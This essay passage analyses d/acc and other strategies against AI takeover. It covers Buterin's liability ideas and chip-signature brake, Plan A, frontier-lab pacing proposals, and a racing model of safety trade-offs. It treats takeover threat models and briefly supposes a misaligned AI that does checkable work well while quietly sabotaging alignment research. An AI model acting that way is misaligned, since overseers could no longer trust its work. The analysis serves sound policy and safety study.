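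Defence looks less effective over a longer horizon. In a slow takeoff with many actors, defence halves the risk of a takeover from 10% to 5%. But if half of the worlds that avoid a takeover still go badly over the following decades, whatever defences they have, defence reduces the total risk of a bad outcome only from 55% to 52.5%.

Making a safer case more likely could reduce risk about as much as the defences do. With the unequal risks and the defences in place, the chance of a takeover is 38% in a fast takeoff with one leader and 5% in a slow takeoff with many actors. A policy that shifted 10 percentage points of probability from the first case to the second would reduce the overall risk by another 3.3 points, compared with 4 points for the entire defensive programme.

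## How proponents have answered: slowing the leader and spreading capability

If making a slow takeoff with many actors more likely could do almost as much good as the defences themselves, d/acc needs a policy for bringing one about. Buterin had none in 2023, and later admitted he had offered only "vague appeals to not build risky forms of superintelligence". He has since backed several ways of slowing AI down, and has looked for ones that would not put a single authority in charge of AI.

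In 2024 Buterin still saw no great hurry. He told 80,000 Hours that he had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would lead to a terrible outcome from about 10% to 8 or 9%, because AI seemed to have improved less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before. He suspected that the earlier jump came from companies discovering how much they could gain by spending more on training, which they could discover only once. This surprised his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, because OpenAI was thought to have spent about $100 million on GPT-4, far less than a large technology company could afford. Buterin was also hedging across timelines of five, fifty and five hundred years, and a defence that took twenty years to build would arrive in time in two of those three cases.

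### Liability and a brake on chips

By January 2025 he had accepted that this was not enough if superintelligence was only about five years away. In his *d/acc* essay that month, he considered what regulation he would support in that case, starting with legal liability.

Buterin preferred liability to rules about how companies build their models, because such rules go out of date. California's SB-1047 bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He wanted to make users liable first, since that would push companies to build tools that do what their users intend. But some users are too poor or too anonymous to be made to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also let victims sue the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. His most distinctive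 idea was to extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause catastrophic harm. Hospitals, laboratories and data centres would then have a financial reason to do the security work that d/acc depends on.

Liability is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but a court can take no more than the company owns, so its expected liability is only $10 million. After a successful AI takeover, there would be no court to enforce liability. Buterin himself noted that liability does not apply to armed forces, which he thought were the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

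As a stronger measure, he proposed giving the world the ability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three different international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could switch off one company's machines and leave another's running. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

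This design limits the power the brake creates. Any of the three bodies could halt large-scale AI everywhere by refusing to sign, but none could use the system to favour a particular company or country.

The time gained by cutting computing power depends on how AI research responds to a shortage of chips. In the earlier example of a software explosion with r = 2, efficiency first doubles in four months. If research output is proportional to the number of AI researchers, a 90% cut lengthens that to 40 months, and a 99% cut to 400. If λ is 0.5, because many of the researchers were duplicating each other's work, a 90% cut lengthens it only to about 13 months, and software could still become four times as efficient during a two-year pause. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow progress further.

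The pause would also stop most of the AI used to design vaccines or look for software flaws, so it would help most with defences held up by construction, manufacturing or regulation. Buterin thought a year or two could achieve a lot, because a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

### Treaties and diffusion

Six months later he was less tentative about slowing AI down. In *My response to AI 2027* he wrote that superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in thirty. He thought the least intrusive and most robust way to delay it was probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Inspectors would need chips whose workings outsiders can verify. Building computers that an AI cannot hack would require such chips too, so he expected the two efforts to help each other. He insisted that the treaty cover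 armed forces, because exempting them would leave secret military projects as the only ones still advancing.

He combined this with measures to spread capability. He supported Public AI, an initiative for publicly provided AI, partly so that the people who run infrastructure could act quickly when new tools appeared. He also defended open-weight models against those who want well-intentioned developers to reach superintelligence before anyone else can use a dangerous model. But he did not think releasing a model openly justified pushing the frontier faster. He wanted followers to catch up without the leader speeding up, but the essay does not explain how to arrange that.

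### What changed in 2026

Buterin's later statements show a clear change in his position on speed and very little change on concentration. His essay "Balance of Power", published in December 2025, warned that automation and economies of scale had broken the old checks on big business, big government and what he called the "Big Mob", according to U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Reveals How to Fight 'Soulless' Centralization* (2025). In February 2026 he rejected "undifferentiated acceleration" of AI in a post quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). Ten days later he criticized a developer who announced an AI agent able to earn money, improve itself and copy itself. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports his view that the task now is to choose the direction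 of progress rather than to "accelerate the exponent even further".

In March Buterin distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, which had raised about $500 million from cryptocurrency he gave it in 2021 and now campaigns politically on AI. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he feared that a well-funded political campaign could produce a result that was "both authoritarian and fragile", such as a ban on open-source systems or a single approved company. He pointed instead to about $40 million he had recently given to research on secure hardware and related systems. The same month he complained that the world has perhaps twenty AI models "that really are more like three", because developers use the same data and train open models on the output of earlier ones.

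Then, in November, Buterin supported an immediate slowdown. Voters in ten American states had just decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 28 of which proposed limits on building them. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, quotes Buterin's response that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good". Buterin argued that the delay would be short, because better algorithms will let today's data centres do within four years what larger ones could have done in two. He also argued that people need the extra time to protect the world against cyberattacks and biological threats, and that delaying AI by a year would delay science by much less, because research depends on so much besides AI.

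In January 2025 he wanted a brake for use only in an emergency. By November 2026 he favoured slowing down without waiting for an emergency, and said that his case did not depend on "controversial 'doomer arguments'". Local votes also suit his dislike of central authority, since no global body decides anything.

But this kind of slowdown could do little against a software-only explosion, which would happen through algorithms improving quickly on existing chips. In his first reason, he assumes that they will keep improving this way. A freeze on construction also leaves the existing data centres with their present owners. A newcomer would have to rent from them to catch up, so the policy could slow the frontier and concentrate it further.

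### Putting the leader's AI to work on defence

Some supporters of d/acc would rather change what the leader does with its AI than hold the leader back. They use the term "cognitive assets" for the AI labour available to a developer, which depends on how much work its chips can produce and how useful that work is. A developer can sell this labour to customers, use it to build better AI, or spend it on defence. If it commits a large share to defence in advance, everyone gets more protection as its lead grows.

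In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-4 do the work of about 15 million people, once their speed is taken into account. A tenth of them could do as much thinking about filters, vaccines and secure code as 1.5 million researchers.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), written for Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt would prioritise tools that improve people's judgement, tools that help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as automated alignment research. Companies will eventually build many of these anyway, so the aim is to have them some months earlier, before the most dangerous systems arrive. People can prepare by collecting the data a tool will need or reserving computing power for it.

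This approach could work in a world with one leader, where Buterin's plan is weakest, but the leader would lose part of its lead. If a company needs twelve months of full effort to reach some level of AI and gives 20% of its AI labour to defence, it will need fifteen months. A rival three months behind that gives no labour to defence will catch up. Developers could avoid this if they all promised the same share through an industry body or wrote it into their charters. Such promises have been hard to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence, and it disbanded the team responsible within a year.

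How much decentralization is lost depends on what the leader hands over. If it publishes the design of an air filter or a vaccine, anyone can inspect and manufacture it, so the world becomes no more dependent on the leader. But the leader can cut off any hospital that accepts protection as a service.

These uses of the leader's AI similarly vary in how much they rely on it being aligned. People can check a proof that a program is secure, or test a filter, no matter who designed it. Alignment research and political advice are much harder to check. A misaligned AI could do the checkable work well and quietly neglect or spoil the rest, much as Kokotajlo feared. AI labour is therefore most trustworthy when the systems are too weak to deceive their users, but that is also when it is least productive.

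### More competitors, less caution

Buterin's answer, keeping several developers close together, may make each of them less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

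Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the most skilled team is ahead of the next by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then expects about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Cutting safety pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

So the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or 1 if the gap Δ is larger than e, without letting the runner-up overtake it. The gap tends to shrink as the number of teams grows, which raises the chance of disaster. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 4, the average gap is 1.33 for two teams and 0.36 for ten.

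| Number of teams | Disaster, full enmity (e = 1) | Disaster, half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 12% |
| 5 | 45% | 27% |
| 10 | 65% | 44% |

The percentages depend on the chosen value of μ. More generally, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind knows how much safety it has to give up.

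This is awkward for d/acc, since Buterin wants a small gap between the leader and its rivals. His best reply is to reject the assumption that the first AI settles everything. If defences let the losers of the race survive and stay independent, losing is less terrible, which is like lowering the enmity, e. In the table, halving the enmity among five teams reduces the risk by about as much as cutting the number of fully hostile teams from five to between two and three. But the defences must exist during the race, or the teams must at least expect them.

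An agreement to slow down is also harder to keep with more developers. If each developer has a 95% chance of honouring a limit in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 90% with two developers and 36% with twenty.

### One Western project or several

The obvious way to reduce the number of competing AI projects is to merge them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2024) considers this option for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level AI. A merger would end the race among Western companies, and the combined project might have a longer lead over China, which it could use to work on safety. Its government could also protect it from spies better than most companies can afford to protect themselves.

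But a national project might lead China to race harder. The project might also lose the drive that comes from competition, and it would be a more tempting target for theft. Most importantly, whoever controlled it would have no domestic rival of similar strength. Hadshar and Davidson were very unsure, but guessed that merging would be harmful on balance because of this concentration of power.

The racing model gives some support to both sides. With four Western companies and one Chinese company, and enmity among them at half the maximum level, the risk of disaster is 27%. Merging the four Western companies would leave two teams and reduce the risk to 12%. But if the merger also turned a commercial race into a fully hostile contest between two states, the risk would be 23%, and most of the benefit would disappear.

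The model also leaves out the counterweight that matters most to Buterin, a second project whose trustworthy AI could resist an unsafe winner or at least expose it. It treats any unsafe winner as a disaster for everyone. If a second project could do either, merging the projects would remove a protection that the percentages do not include. The amount of protection depends on whether the separate projects would have produced AIs with different flaws.

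### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, described what it would like to happen instead in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the proposal would delay superintelligence to 2040. The plan starts from an agreement between the United States and China and is designed for two governments that expect each other to cheat.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the visible size of data centres, and expect to find 98.5% of them. All of these chips would go to licensed data centres that each side could inspect. Existing companies would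 keep training models there, up to a capability limit that both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the limit at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment. China might agree because it shares some of the same fears and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

Kokotajlo gave four principles behind the plan in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Governments should buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. Companies should publish how they train their models. Access to AI should spread widely, and other companies and countries should be free to catch up with the frontier. Finally, progress should be reversible. If the agreement collapsed, the parties would destroy any data centres built since it was made, because otherwise the race would restart with ten or a hundred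 times as many chips as before. Buterin's one- or two-year brake has the same problem on a smaller scale if factories keep making chips during it.

The third principle is close to d/acc, and Kokotajlo says it follows from the first two, because everyone else catches up when the leaders cannot race ahead and have to publish their methods. The ceiling also answers the finding that information makes races more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners only if it is free to go faster, and the ceiling prevents that.

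The plan cannot last indefinitely. Alexander thinks the treaty might collapse, as most arms-control treaties eventually have, and that cheaper chips will make it harder to enforce. A country could also hide the missing 1.5% of its chips and run a secret project on them. In the model of a software explosion with r = 2, a 64-fold gain that takes about a year with all the chips would take 66 years with 1.5% of them. With λ at 0.5, the same gain takes about 16 months with all the chips and about eight times as long, or 11 years, with 1.5% of them. This is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade. The secret project might be faster than this, because it could also read everything the open projects published.

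Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it does happen, he estimates a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe, but he still considers every alternative worse.

Plan A conflicts with Buterin's aims over who would hold power. Frontier AI would spread across many companies and countries, but two governments would decide who gets chips and how capable AI may become. Alexander calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Once everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would also give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while humans continued to make policy. Buterin says he wants safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", but Plan A eventually requires good AIs to be in charge.

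### Calls for pacing from the companies

Two months later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made a less demanding proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then for coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally for agreements that include authoritarian governments. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that AI should advance more slowly, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express.

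Employees of frontier laboratories had added to the pressure with an open letter, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of playing with people's lives. Income Magazine's *Şeful Anthropic cere încetinirea dezvoltării AI* reports that Amodei thought even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want companies to stop training models, and he said that under his plan they need not lose their commercial advantage, nor the United States its position.

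That last assurance separates his proposal from both Plan A and d/acc. It includes strict limits on exports of AI chips, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes, so the leaders would slow down while the countries behind them were kept short of hardware. Amodei also asked for exemptions from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate legally. Altman did not think they needed to wait for an exemption. An agreement among the leading companies about how fast to innovate is close to what competition law exists to prevent, and it could shield them from new competitors as well as protect the public from AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the evaluators but added that AI must not be "controlled by a handful of entities".

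Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. The export limits make that accusation easy to believe and may make the plan's international stage harder to reach.

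By December Amodei had written a second essay with five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The limit comes closer than the September plan to dealing with a software-only explosion, because it would restrict what companies do with the chips they already have. Enforcing it would require a measure of speed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly they predict text. That would catch improvements in initial training but could miss those from later training or from running more copies.

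### Who catches up during a slowdown

Whether agreed slowing is compatible with distributed power depends largely on what followers may do in the meantime. Suppose the leader's AI is 16 times as capable as a follower's, a gap of four doublings, and an agreement holds the leader to one doubling a year. If the follower can copy published methods and buy chips, it might manage two doublings a year and draw level after four years. If export limits hold it to one doubling every two years, the leader will be 64 times as capable after the same four years. The frontier slows by the same amount in both cases. Buterin's chip brake falls between them because it slows everyone equally, which keeps the capability ratio constant unless followers can copy the leader's work.

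A ceiling with open research is therefore compatible with many frontier developers, and may be the surest way to get them, but it is much less compatible with wide ownership of the chips. Inspectors could enforce Plan A because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries can declare. If that power were spread over millions of private machines, as a thorough decentralizer might want, nobody could verify a limit without the intrusive surveillance that d/acc is meant to avoid.

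Buterin and Alexander both accept that technology will eventually spread the hardware anyway. Alexander writes that once a university department's equipment can train a dangerous AI, agreements between countries that distrust each other become impossible. That date, along with politics, limits how much time any slowdown can gain for building defences.
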